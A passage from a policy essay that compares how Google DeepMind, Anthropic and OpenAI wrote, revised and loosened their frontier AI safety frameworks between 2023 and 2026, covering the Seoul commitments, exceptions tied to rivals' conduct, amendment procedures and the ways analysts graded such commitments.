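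But the argument is stronger for the thresholds than for the safeguards. Google DeepMind assigned a security level to each capability less than nine months later. It called those assignments provisional and still described the framework as exploratory, so the science had evidently not settled by then. It could therefore have published provisional assignments in 2024. Shah's clarifications were also helpful, but they were a researcher's reply to a critic rather than company policy, so nobody could have held Google to them.

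### The promise in Seoul

Four days after publishing the framework, Google made a much plainer promise. On 21 May, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, including "Google / Google DeepMind", had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.

Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company must explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and it may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below them. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

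The verb is about as strong as it could be, and this time the "or" restricts the company further, because it rules out both development and deployment. Unlike a policy on a website, the promise was also made to two governments. They had asked for it, announced it and could complain if a company broke it.

The condition is much less binding than the verb. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model exceeds them. The ban applies only if mitigations "cannot be applied", so a company whose safeguards are late might say that they can be applied and soon will be. The signatories also said their approaches might change, but promised to explain any changes publicly.

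Google's CCLs marked the point at which a model "may pose heightened risk" without safeguards, which could fall short of intolerable risk. Google had therefore promised to stop when risk became intolerable, but had not yet defined that threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, nevertheless welcomed the companies' "commitments to halt their models" in the British announcement, but added that governments would also need to regulate. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, spoke more mildly of "important best practices".

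Stein-Perlman wrote before the summit, and his description of the framework was mostly accurate. Within a week, however, Google had made a commitment to stop. The commitment was in a different document and depended on the framework for the conditions under which it applied.

### Version 2.0

The companies had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind issued a second version of its framework on 4 February. The accompanying post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), said that the company had put the framework into practice when evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. By its own account, Google DeepMind achieved the aim it had set for early 2025, though it had been careful not to promise this.

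Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) finally matched security levels to capabilities, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which level 5 is the strictest. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with a mass-casualty weapon or a serious cyberattack, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it completely.

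Google DeepMind deserves more credit for making the lower recommendations than for the level of security they set. In version 1.0, the first step above the status quo already corresponded roughly to RAND's level 3. The company now recommended less than that for three of its five misuse thresholds. It argued that poorly resourced terrorists are unlikely to be able to steal a model's weights, that better AI may strengthen cyberdefence as well as attack, and that strict security slows down research. It also said that its actual security might often exceed the minimum. Even so, recommendations this low come close to ensuring that "appropriate" safeguards are always ready.

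Google DeepMind presented these levels as advice to the whole industry. It wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic took a similar position a year later. The Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose rivals are careless.

The 2025 version also weakened the sentence about a halt. In 2024, the company could either halt or do something else that would keep the model within the limit. In 2025, if readily available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until the company could apply adequate ones. The sentence no longer mentioned keeping the model within the limit. The company also dropped the sixfold testing interval and said instead that it intended to test "regularly".

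The rule on releases became much firmer. Once a model reached a CCL for misuse, staff had to develop safeguards and write a safety case for them. Google DeepMind would make the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. Version 1.0 had no condition this clear. But a footnote narrowed the rule by defining general availability as a public release meant for production use without significant restrictions. Within two months, the difference between general availability and other kinds of public release had become important.

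### Did the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro break the Seoul commitments?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the best model on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document that normally reports its safety tests. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

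Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different explanation on 3 April, saying the model was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME counted eight pages and Fortune six, and the card contained little about safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It mentioned external testers but didn't name them.

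In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the agencies and companies that tested its models.

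Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the British institute and others had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the outside testers. But it acknowledged that it had given Gemini 2.5 to the British institute only after the release.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. In Seoul, the companies affirmed that they would publicly report what their models could do, but they set no deadline, so a late report does not clearly break that promise. It is still a poor way to keep it, because people want a safety report when they start using a model, and a company that meant to publish weeks later could easily have said so at the summit.

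Google had also promised to assess risks before deploying a model. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses it of breaking the spirit of this promise, because the first report came late and didn't mention external testing. Google said it had done its own tests before deployment, and nobody has shown otherwise. The Seoul text asks companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion. The delay raises some doubt about how complete the early tests were, but it doesn't prove that Google skipped them.

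PauseAI's strongest charge concerns the promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing a model. Google could easily have kept this promise, since "if at all" meant that an honest "not yet" would have been enough. Instead, Google avoided the question when reporters asked it directly in April, and gave a proper answer only in late August. The text sets no deadline here either, but leaving a direct question unanswered for five months is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain. The parliamentarians seem to have been right on this point, although Google's eventual answer repaired some of the damage.

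TIME noted that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to set enforceable transparency rules if companies kept doing this.

The critics relied on the Seoul commitments because Google DeepMind's own framework contained almost nothing they could cite. Version 2.0 contains no promise to publish test results. The company only "aimed" to inform governments if a model reached a CCL and posed a serious risk that nobody had dealt with. Google's excuse that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental did not satisfy the parliamentarians, but it would have been a fairly good one under the framework. Even if the model had reached a CCL, Google could have argued that an experimental release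 was not "general availability" and so did not need an approved safety case.

### Firmer rules, vaguer thresholds

Three weeks after the letter, Google DeepMind removed that excuse in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which required an approved safety case before any "external deployments" of a model that had reached a CCL for misuse. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company would also require a safety case before its own staff made large-scale use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI asked only for better security in that situation.

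Google DeepMind also stopped calling the whole framework exploratory, though it kept the word for some parts, including the one on misaligned models. It removed the statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies.

It moved in the opposite direction on halting development. It dropped the sentence about putting development on hold and instead listed the conditions under which the company would consider a model's risk acceptable. Further development is acceptable if the weights have the recommended level of security, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One example of adequate security is a level that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google DeepMind could therefore continue training a dangerous model with less security than it recommended, as long as its rivals secured similar models no better. In 2023, Anthropic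 had refused to judge its models against other companies' because it feared a race to the bottom.

The same comparison appears in the rules for release. If similar models with weak safeguards are already publicly available, Google may treat this as evidence that releasing its own adds little risk. That may well be correct as an estimate of the harm caused by one more model, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry because each careless release makes the next one easier to justify.

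Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so the company could apparently have found a risk acceptable on other grounds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses only "if", which turns the conditions from examples into something much more like a test.

As the consequences of crossing a threshold became more definite, the thresholds became vaguer. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind illustrated the threshold for accelerating AI research with a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, the model had to have accelerated progress "substantially" from historical rates, with no figure given. The cyberattack threshold in version 2.0 referred to a tenfold reduction in cost, while the one in version 3.0 refers to enough help for "additional expected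 harm at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues called this sharpening the definitions. The new wording does direct attention to the harm that matters, but two people looking at the same test results could more easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

| | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
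| Halting development | "Would" halt or add protocols | A plan "may involve" a halt | No sentence about a halt | No sentence about a halt |
| Security for each CCL | No match between the two | Recommended levels | Recommended levels, or security the company finds adequate | As in 3.0, with a higher level for misuse |
| Release of a model at a misuse CCL | Only with "appropriate" safeguards | General release only with an approved safety case | Any external release only with an approved safety case | As in 3.0 |
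| Example of faster AI research | Threefold | Twofold | No figure | No figure |

Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for misuse to a new "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm, so that the company would have to assess and reduce some risks earlier. In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of staff at the research organisation GovAI welcomed both changes but complained that nothing explained how significant harm differs from severe harm for biological and similar weapons. The reviewer also wrote that Google DeepMind "commits to" the higher security standard, although the company's own verb is still "recommend".

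The problem of planning in advance remains after every revision. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind still lists "proactive mitigation plans" among the core components of a good framework. But it also wrote that the specific safeguards "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached" (a tracked or critical capability level), because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. In 2024 it at least intended to write its plan after the early warning. Now it may wait to choose the details until the model has the capability the warning was about. Its reason is sensible, and the approved safety case should still stop it from releasing a model that reaches a misuse level before the safeguards are ready, but there is no comparable protection during development.

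### When models came close

Google has since had models near a CCL. TIME reported that the results Google added for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 included "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though Google did not yet consider them dangerous. Later models came closer. In an extract quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that this model, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not give attackers enough help to reach the CCL. It added, "we continue to deploy mitigations in this domain."

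Google therefore treated the alert as a reason to look more closely and keep working on safeguards, and it released the models. All versions of the framework allow this. An alert means that a model might reach the CCL before the next round of tests, so if the safety margin is real, one would hope to find the next model still below the CCL. Google also published the result, which the framework did not require.

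It is harder to say whether Google would have acted differently if it had wanted to avoid the stricter rules. An alert leads to analysis and a response plan, while reaching a CCL for misuse requires a safety case and approval before release. A model reaches that CCL when it gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Google decides when that has happened. Version 3.1 also allows the company to respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. That is reasonable when a test goes off too early. The provision developed from the 2024 option to respond to an alarm with more precise tests, but it lacks the accompanying statement that no model should reach a CCL before its security is ready.

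## Who could change or waive the rules, and on what grounds?

All three companies said from the start that they expected to revise their frameworks. This is sensible for documents about technology that nobody has built yet, but it lets a company avoid an inconvenient rule by rewriting it instead of breaking it. A company can also use an exception already in the text. How easily it can do either depends on who has to agree and what it has to tell outsiders.

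### Who had to agree to a change

Anthropic had the most formal procedure in 2023. Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic could make changes only with the approval of its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. It also promised to record any change in the published document before putting it into effect. It expected most changes to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a set of tests.

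The Trust had a right to give its opinion on changes but no veto. The board could have approved a change over the trustees' objections, though directors would presumably hesitate to ignore people who could replace some of them. Anthropic also promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it set no minimum notice period, so it could have published a new version and applied it the same day.

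At OpenAI, any team could propose a change by submitting new wording with the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the proposal, and its chair passed it to the company's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person he designated. Leadership made the final decision, which only the board could reverse. Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, and it could decide without them, since the group had no power to "filibuster". OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without waiting for the directors to ask.

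Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their boards the final say, but Anthropic's old rule stayed in force unless the directors approved a new one, whereas OpenAI's new rule took effect unless the directors objected. Directors are often busy and seldom enjoy confronting a chief executive. The failure of OpenAI's previous board to remove Sam Altman probably made the new directors less willing to overrule him.

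OpenAI's procedure also had no step for telling the public. The company promised only to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and staff, though it did publish its second version with a list of changes. That version kept much the same arrangement, overseen by a board committee, and added a promise to review the framework at least once a year.

Google DeepMind's first framework described no procedure for changing or waiving its rules. The company said it would review the document periodically and publish revisions as appropriate, but it didn't say who would approve them. By version 3.1, it promised a review at least once a year, or sooner if it had reason to think that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, was no longer adequate. The review must also cover whether the company followed the framework, which is a useful addition. "The appropriate corporate governance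 bodies" then review the new text, but Google DeepMind doesn't name them or say whether they can reject it.

Anthropic has kept its procedure largely intact. In version 3.1, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company now promises to publish a new version "prior to or on" the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Anthropic announced version 3.0, which ended the promise to pause, on the day it took effect, so outsiders did not learn of the change beforehand.

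Anthropic has also begun revising its framework more often. Almost thirteen months passed between its first and second versions, but it issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of these were minor, and one strengthened oversight by letting the Trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's page of past versions includes copies with the changes marked for several of the small updates, but not for the 2026 rewrite. Such a copy would be hard to read, but readers most need help finding what was removed when the whole document has been rewritten.

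### The trouble with stopping alone

The usual reason for an exception is that rivals may not stop. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one and needs to pause for six months to secure a dangerous new model. The careless developer catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the careful one resumes. The dangerous model is still released, but by a company with worse safeguards.

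This is a real difficulty, but the example makes the case for continuing look stronger than it is. The pause creates three months in which nobody has the model, and a government might use that time. If the careful company continues, there will eventually be two dangerous models for thieves to steal instead of one. The careless company may also be moving quickly because it is trying to catch up with a rival. Whether stopping alone does more harm than good depends on facts about rivals that a company can't easily observe and is unlikely to judge impartially.

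In 2023, METR suggested a clause for developers' policies that would let a developer continue scaling past its own limits in some scenarios if it believed that the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. While it continued scaling, it would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

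METR said that a developer using the clause had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was "no longer safe". The developer also had to make clear that the catastrophic risks were immediate and that its own systems were among the causes.

This is a good clause because it would be hard to invoke. Most of the conditions are matters of opinion, and a company with a product to sell will find it easy to believe that its rivals are reckless. But it is much harder for a chief executive to tell the whole staff that the model they are building could cause a catastrophe now, and that they are going to build it anyway. Some of them would resign, and a government that was told the same thing would find it awkward to do nothing. A company would probably use the clause only if it believed the conditions were met. METR didn't ask for a public announcement,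 but the news would probably leak before long.

Although the clause excused a developer from stopping, METR also expected it to keep rigorously testing how dangerous its models were and improving its safeguards, partly to avoid having to make such an admission.

### The exceptions the companies wrote

None of the companies adopted METR's clause unchanged. OpenAI's 2023 framework had no exception based on rivals' actions, but its leadership had little need for one because it could approve changes to the framework the same way it approved any other decision. The provisions that companies did write differ most in what they require a company to admit.

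| | Condition | Who judges it | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion (2023) | Rivals' scaling is unacceptably dangerous and other remedies have failed | The developer | To staff, board and state authorities, that its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Its case for loosening the rules, publicly "to the extent possible" |
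| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Publicly, that it has adjusted its safeguards, with information showing that they still exceed the rival's |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (2026) | No duty to delay unless Anthropic clearly leads or its rivals are demonstrably careful | Anthropic, with approval from its board and the Trust in some cases | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its lobbying for regulation |
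| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Similar models have weaker safeguards or security | Google DeepMind | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's 2023 exception was the narrowest. Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with poor security wouldn't qualify. The words "such as" leave room for other emergencies, but those would have to be about as extreme. Even then, Anthropic wrote only that it "could envisage" substantially loosening the rules. Its board could loosen them anyway, so the passage mainly warned readers that this might happen and added a requirement to consult governments.

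A footnote in the same document allowed a quite different kind of relaxation. Anthropic might move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if the world got better at defending itself against biological or cyber attacks, or if dangerous information became more widely available. The existence of rivals' dangerous models would still not justify the move.

Under version 2 of its framework, from 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. It must also judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

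These conditions could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably, though not in secret. Suppose its filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 20. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30 and still be more protective. It could argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because anybody who got past its filters could have used the rival's model. The least careful company with a comparable model would thus set the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't go below it.

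The admission is also weaker than the one METR wanted, and easier to make publicly. A company using METR's clause has to say that what it is doing is dangerous, whereas OpenAI has to conclude that its adjustment makes no meaningful difference and then announce the adjustment.

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without announcing it. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, based on whatever public evidence exists about their safeguards. This is a lower standard of proof than rigorous confirmation. OpenAI might say that this provision helps it judge whether safeguards meet the requirement, while the other changes the requirement. But a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk is vague enough that the company could probably get the same result without using the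 provision that requires disclosure.

### Anthropic's exception becomes the rule

By 2026, Anthropic promised to delay only in two situations, both involving models of its own that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Previously, it had promised to pause, with an exception for emergencies. Under version 3.1, if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Finally, it promises to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard where this would cost no more than it cost the rival, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

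The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and any delay reduces that lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed six months to make its model safe, the duty would expire after about three months.

Under the second promise, Anthropic owes no delay if a single relevant competitor is careless, even if every other rival with a highly capable model is exemplary. Doubt also favours continuing, since both promises require clear or strong evidence and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information. Under the 2023 rules, an inconclusive analysis would have left a pause in force.

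These conditions now matter in practice, because in November 2026 Anthropic reported meeting the threshold that triggers the promises. Amodei nevertheless called that month's delay voluntary, so presumably Anthropic didn't think either situation applied. With its rivals so close behind, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have had clear evidence that it was alone.

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the disclosure rules closest to METR's. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk, and justifies continuing partly by comparison with its rivals, it has to explain the comparison in a published risk report. It also has to describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation, though METR's rules would have required it to exhaust such efforts first. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if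 the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. That comes close to admitting that its scaling is "no longer safe", which a company would find uncomfortable.

However, the explanation could come well after the decision, because Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months. It must provide a shorter analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model. The company may also redact the public version. Since July 2026, it has had to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, who now get a minimally redacted one. METR had wanted the company to be explicit with its employees, most of whom will still see most of the argument.

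If the comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto, which it has never had over the policy itself. If the comparison plays a smaller role, Anthropic must still make the disclosures, but the Trust has no veto. Anthropic decides how large a role the comparison played. The board could also delete the Trust's veto from the policy after only consulting the Trust.

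### Google DeepMind and the smaller exceptions

Google DeepMind has no separate clause for rivals because it considers them as part of its ordinary judgement of risk. It counts other companies' weak safeguards when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It also says it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model is no more capable than public ones with weaker security, or if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It doesn't promise to announce such a decision, or to stay ahead of the company it is comparing itself with. An outsider would have trouble telling when Google DeepMind had made an exception, since on paper it would only have assessed a model and found the risk acceptable.

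Google DeepMind lists other companies' safeguards as a factor for models that people might misuse, but not for deciding whether a model that accelerates AI research is safe to deploy. The omission makes sense, because a rival's uncontrolled research model would not make Google's easier to control.

All three companies also left room for humbler exceptions, which they are likely to use more often than the dramatic ones:

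- In 2023, Anthropic would consider switching off its misuse filters for a very few low-risk uses, case by case, provided its own staff were actively involved.
- Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a small private release, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous model falls under the 2025 framework at all.
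- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", under version 3.1.

That version also lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards it describes in a risk report, as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. Anthropic commits only that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Any workable policy needs someone to interpret it and some tolerance for unusual cases, but a series of small interpretations can have the same effect as one large exception, without any step that looks like a decision to waive the rules.

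### Can a company bind itself with a rule it can rewrite?

Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the 2026 rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. He expected some people to be upset at losing the sense that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". But he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and said it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

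The warning was not very clear in 2023. Readers of version 1.0's emergency passage and footnote would not have understood that the promise to pause could end because ordinary competitors hadn't made the same promise. Karnofsky's description may fit later versions better.

He is right that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In the *Odyssey*, where the image of the mast comes from, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The plan works because the sailors obey the earlier order and ignore the later one. Anthropic gave nobody an order like that. Its board could change the policy whenever the company's own executives persuaded it to.

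A company's policy can bind its employees even though the company can rewrite it. Hobbes argued that a promise to oneself isn't binding because the person who made it can release himself, and that objection would be decisive if a company were one person. But people have to pay a tax today even if parliament can repeal it next month, because they can't repeal it on their own. Similarly, a product manager at Anthropic who wanted to release a model without the required safeguards in 2024 couldn't change the policy himself. He would have had to convince the chief executive and then the board, knowing that the company would publish the change.

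A rule is weakest when the person it restrains can also rewrite it. OpenAI's framework bound its researchers fairly tightly, but it bound its chief executive only as far as the board was willing to intervene. Anthropic's executives needed the board's consent before changing the rules, which is a firmer restraint, though how firm depends on how independent the directors are.

Publishing changes also provides some accountability. Outsiders know that Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 because the company recorded the change and gave a reason. Readers' questions about version 3.0 led to clearer wording in version 3.1 within six weeks. But readers could comment only after the change, so they could improve the wording but not save the promise. Outsiders cannot tell how often the procedure has prevented a bad amendment, because Anthropic's published list contains only adopted changes.

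GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy included a procedural promise to update it regularly. Anthropic kept that promise when it revised its other commitments, so it is unfair to criticize the company merely for changing the policy.

None of the three companies required changes to a rule to be made a set time before the rule was due to apply, so outsiders have never been able to count on a rule for longer than it takes a company to meet and change it. Even if a company must first consult someone and publish its reasons, it can do both at the last minute, when outsiders have no time to make other plans. If changes had to be made by an earlier deadline, outsiders could rely on the rule once that deadline had passed.

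### Keeping a rule and keeping it in place

The companies promised to follow their policies, but they did not promise to keep them unchanged. An outsider therefore has to ask both whether a company obeyed a rule while it was in force and how long the company kept it in force.

In 2024, Anthropic missed the deadline for a round of tests and extended its testing interval afterwards. Had it extended the interval a week before the deadline, it would have had no lapse to report, even though it would have run the same tests on the same dates. Its retreat on ASL-4 was larger but breached nothing, because Anthropic removed the promise before it fell due.

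Compliance with a rule is weak evidence that the rule restrained anybody. No release seems to have broken OpenAI's 2023 limit on deployment, but OpenAI replaced that limit at about the point when it expected the limit to start to matter. In the replacement document, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to meet it. Such timing looks bad, and it recurs. An innocent explanation is that companies examine a rule most closely when they are about to need it, and by then they know more than when they wrote it. A less innocent one is that they change the rule because following it is about to become a burden. Companies would publish much the same reasons in either case, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

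A company could remove much of the suspicion about rule changes by promising that any looser rule would apply only to models it had not yet begun to train. This would prevent it from relaxing a standard for a model about to fail it, but the company could still learn from experience, tighten its rules at once and keep an exception for real emergencies. None of the procedures described here includes such a promise.

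## How did analysts decide which texts counted as commitments?

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman read Google DeepMind's first framework and found no commitments in it. Three months later, METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which placed the same framework's "put on hold" sentence under the description "commitments to stop deploying". They disagreed because they were asking different questions about the text, not because either had misquoted it. Most of the people who later graded, scored or coded the three frameworks also asked different questions. Some judged the wording, and others judged its precision, the company's likely behavior, or whether anyone could hold the company to account.

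### Matching passages by theme

METR wanted to show what the three frameworks had in common. It picked eight themes, such as the security of model weights and the timing of tests, wrote a description of each, and quoted relevant passages from all three documents below it. Each description therefore had to fit all three texts.

The three passages on halting contain different promises. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause". OpenAI also used the word "commit", but for "ensuring there are sufficient mitigations" to bring a critical model's score back down to high. Its ban on further development comes one sentence earlier and has no such verb. Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols". OpenAI's flat rule about deployment is not in this group because METR filed it under deployment safeguards.

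METR grouped the passages from all three companies because they address what to do if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards. Thirteen of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had yet to publish a framework, and a list of what the existing frameworks covered was probably more useful to them than a ranking.

The method overstates a company's commitment when the description is stronger than the passage quoted from its framework. METR described the timing of tests as "requirements" and wrote that all three frameworks "require" tests, both after a significant rise in effective compute and at regular intervals. That description fully fits only Anthropic. The Google DeepMind passage quoted just below it uses the word "aiming", and OpenAI promised to test as often as needed but set no regular interval.

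Elsewhere METR's descriptions are too weak. It called the companies' plans for accountability "exploratory intentions", which fits Google DeepMind's statement that it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting outsiders. But OpenAI had written that independent third parties "will" audit its scorecard evaluations. METR also listed efforts to bring out a model's full abilities as "intentions", although the Anthropic passage it quoted contains the words "we commit". Because METR used a single label for three texts of different strength, it sometimes overstated the weakest and sometimes understated the strongest, so its errors did not always favor the companies.

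Stein-Perlman had only one text to describe, so he could examine each verb separately. He also asked whether the company had described its response in enough detail for anyone to hold it to that response. His reading of the language on testing is clearly better than METR's, because "aiming to" doesn't require anything. METR's reading is stronger on halting, where Google DeepMind's "would" reads like a rule.

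Other comparisons also rely on structure. Bengio and colleagues define if-then commitments as protocols that trigger "specific responses", so Google DeepMind's first framework may not qualify, because it left the responses for later. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, found that all three had similar "bones". They do, but frameworks with the same structure can bind their developers to very different things.

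### Would the company honour the spirit of its text?

In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the beta framework partly by whether OpenAI would honour its spirit, which close reading can't establish. He found the text very vague in places and thought it relied on OpenAI to do so.

OpenAI's "reasonably assure" sentence about critical models can be read strictly or loosely. Someone studying the wording can point out this ambiguity and say which reading the grammar favours. To judge the spirit of the sentence, an analyst also needs to know which reading OpenAI's leaders would choose if a rival were about to overtake them. The evidence for that is outside the document, for example in how the company handled earlier releases.

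Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so that it could support a pause is loose, but an early reader of the policy saw signs that the company had begun to act on it, and took them as evidence that it was serious about the policy as a whole. Mowshowitz liked OpenAI's label "Beta" for its document, and preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy", which he and many others thought inaccurate. A modest title may be a sign of a company's candour, but it doesn't make any rule firmer.

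The weakness of this approach is that two people with different opinions of Sam Altman will reach different verdicts on the same sentence, and neither can prove the other wrong until OpenAI faces the choice. Even then the evidence may be mixed. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to Astra with a narrower step than its duty to halt seemed to call for, and in September it stopped far more work than any of its rules required. The text also adds less the more a reader has to rely on a company's good faith.

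Distrust can also affect how analysts read a text. *Taking control* (2023), a report on extinction risk from AI, cited METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy in objecting that a company could break its responsible scaling policy "at its own discretion" if it thought a competitor too dangerous. The report was right that the company itself would decide, but it omitted the conditions, such as the admission that METR's clause required and Anthropic's restriction to extreme emergencies.

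Better conditions would probably not have resolved the objections in *Taking control*, which also argued that such policies presume AI development is safe until somebody proves otherwise and leave companies in charge of managing extinction risks. A critic could also reject the promises without thinking them empty. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* called the approach "a nice attempt at committing to specific practices" but predicted that it would do more harm than good by default.

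### Precision and strictness

Some reviewers accepted that a company had made commitments and examined how precisely it had stated them. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. The government had asked companies to set risk thresholds and commit to specific safeguards in advance, and to prepare to pause if they reached a threshold without those safeguards.

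IAPS wanted Anthropic to define its safety levels by verifiable risk thresholds. It looked at how much risk other industries tolerate from events that kill at least 1,000 people, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The "maximum" tolerances in the literature ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, and "broadly acceptable" tolerances were generally a hundred times stricter. IAPS tentatively suggested the maximum range for ASL-4 and the broadly acceptable range for ASL-3, and thought Anthropic's existing thresholds probably allowed more risk than these ranges would.

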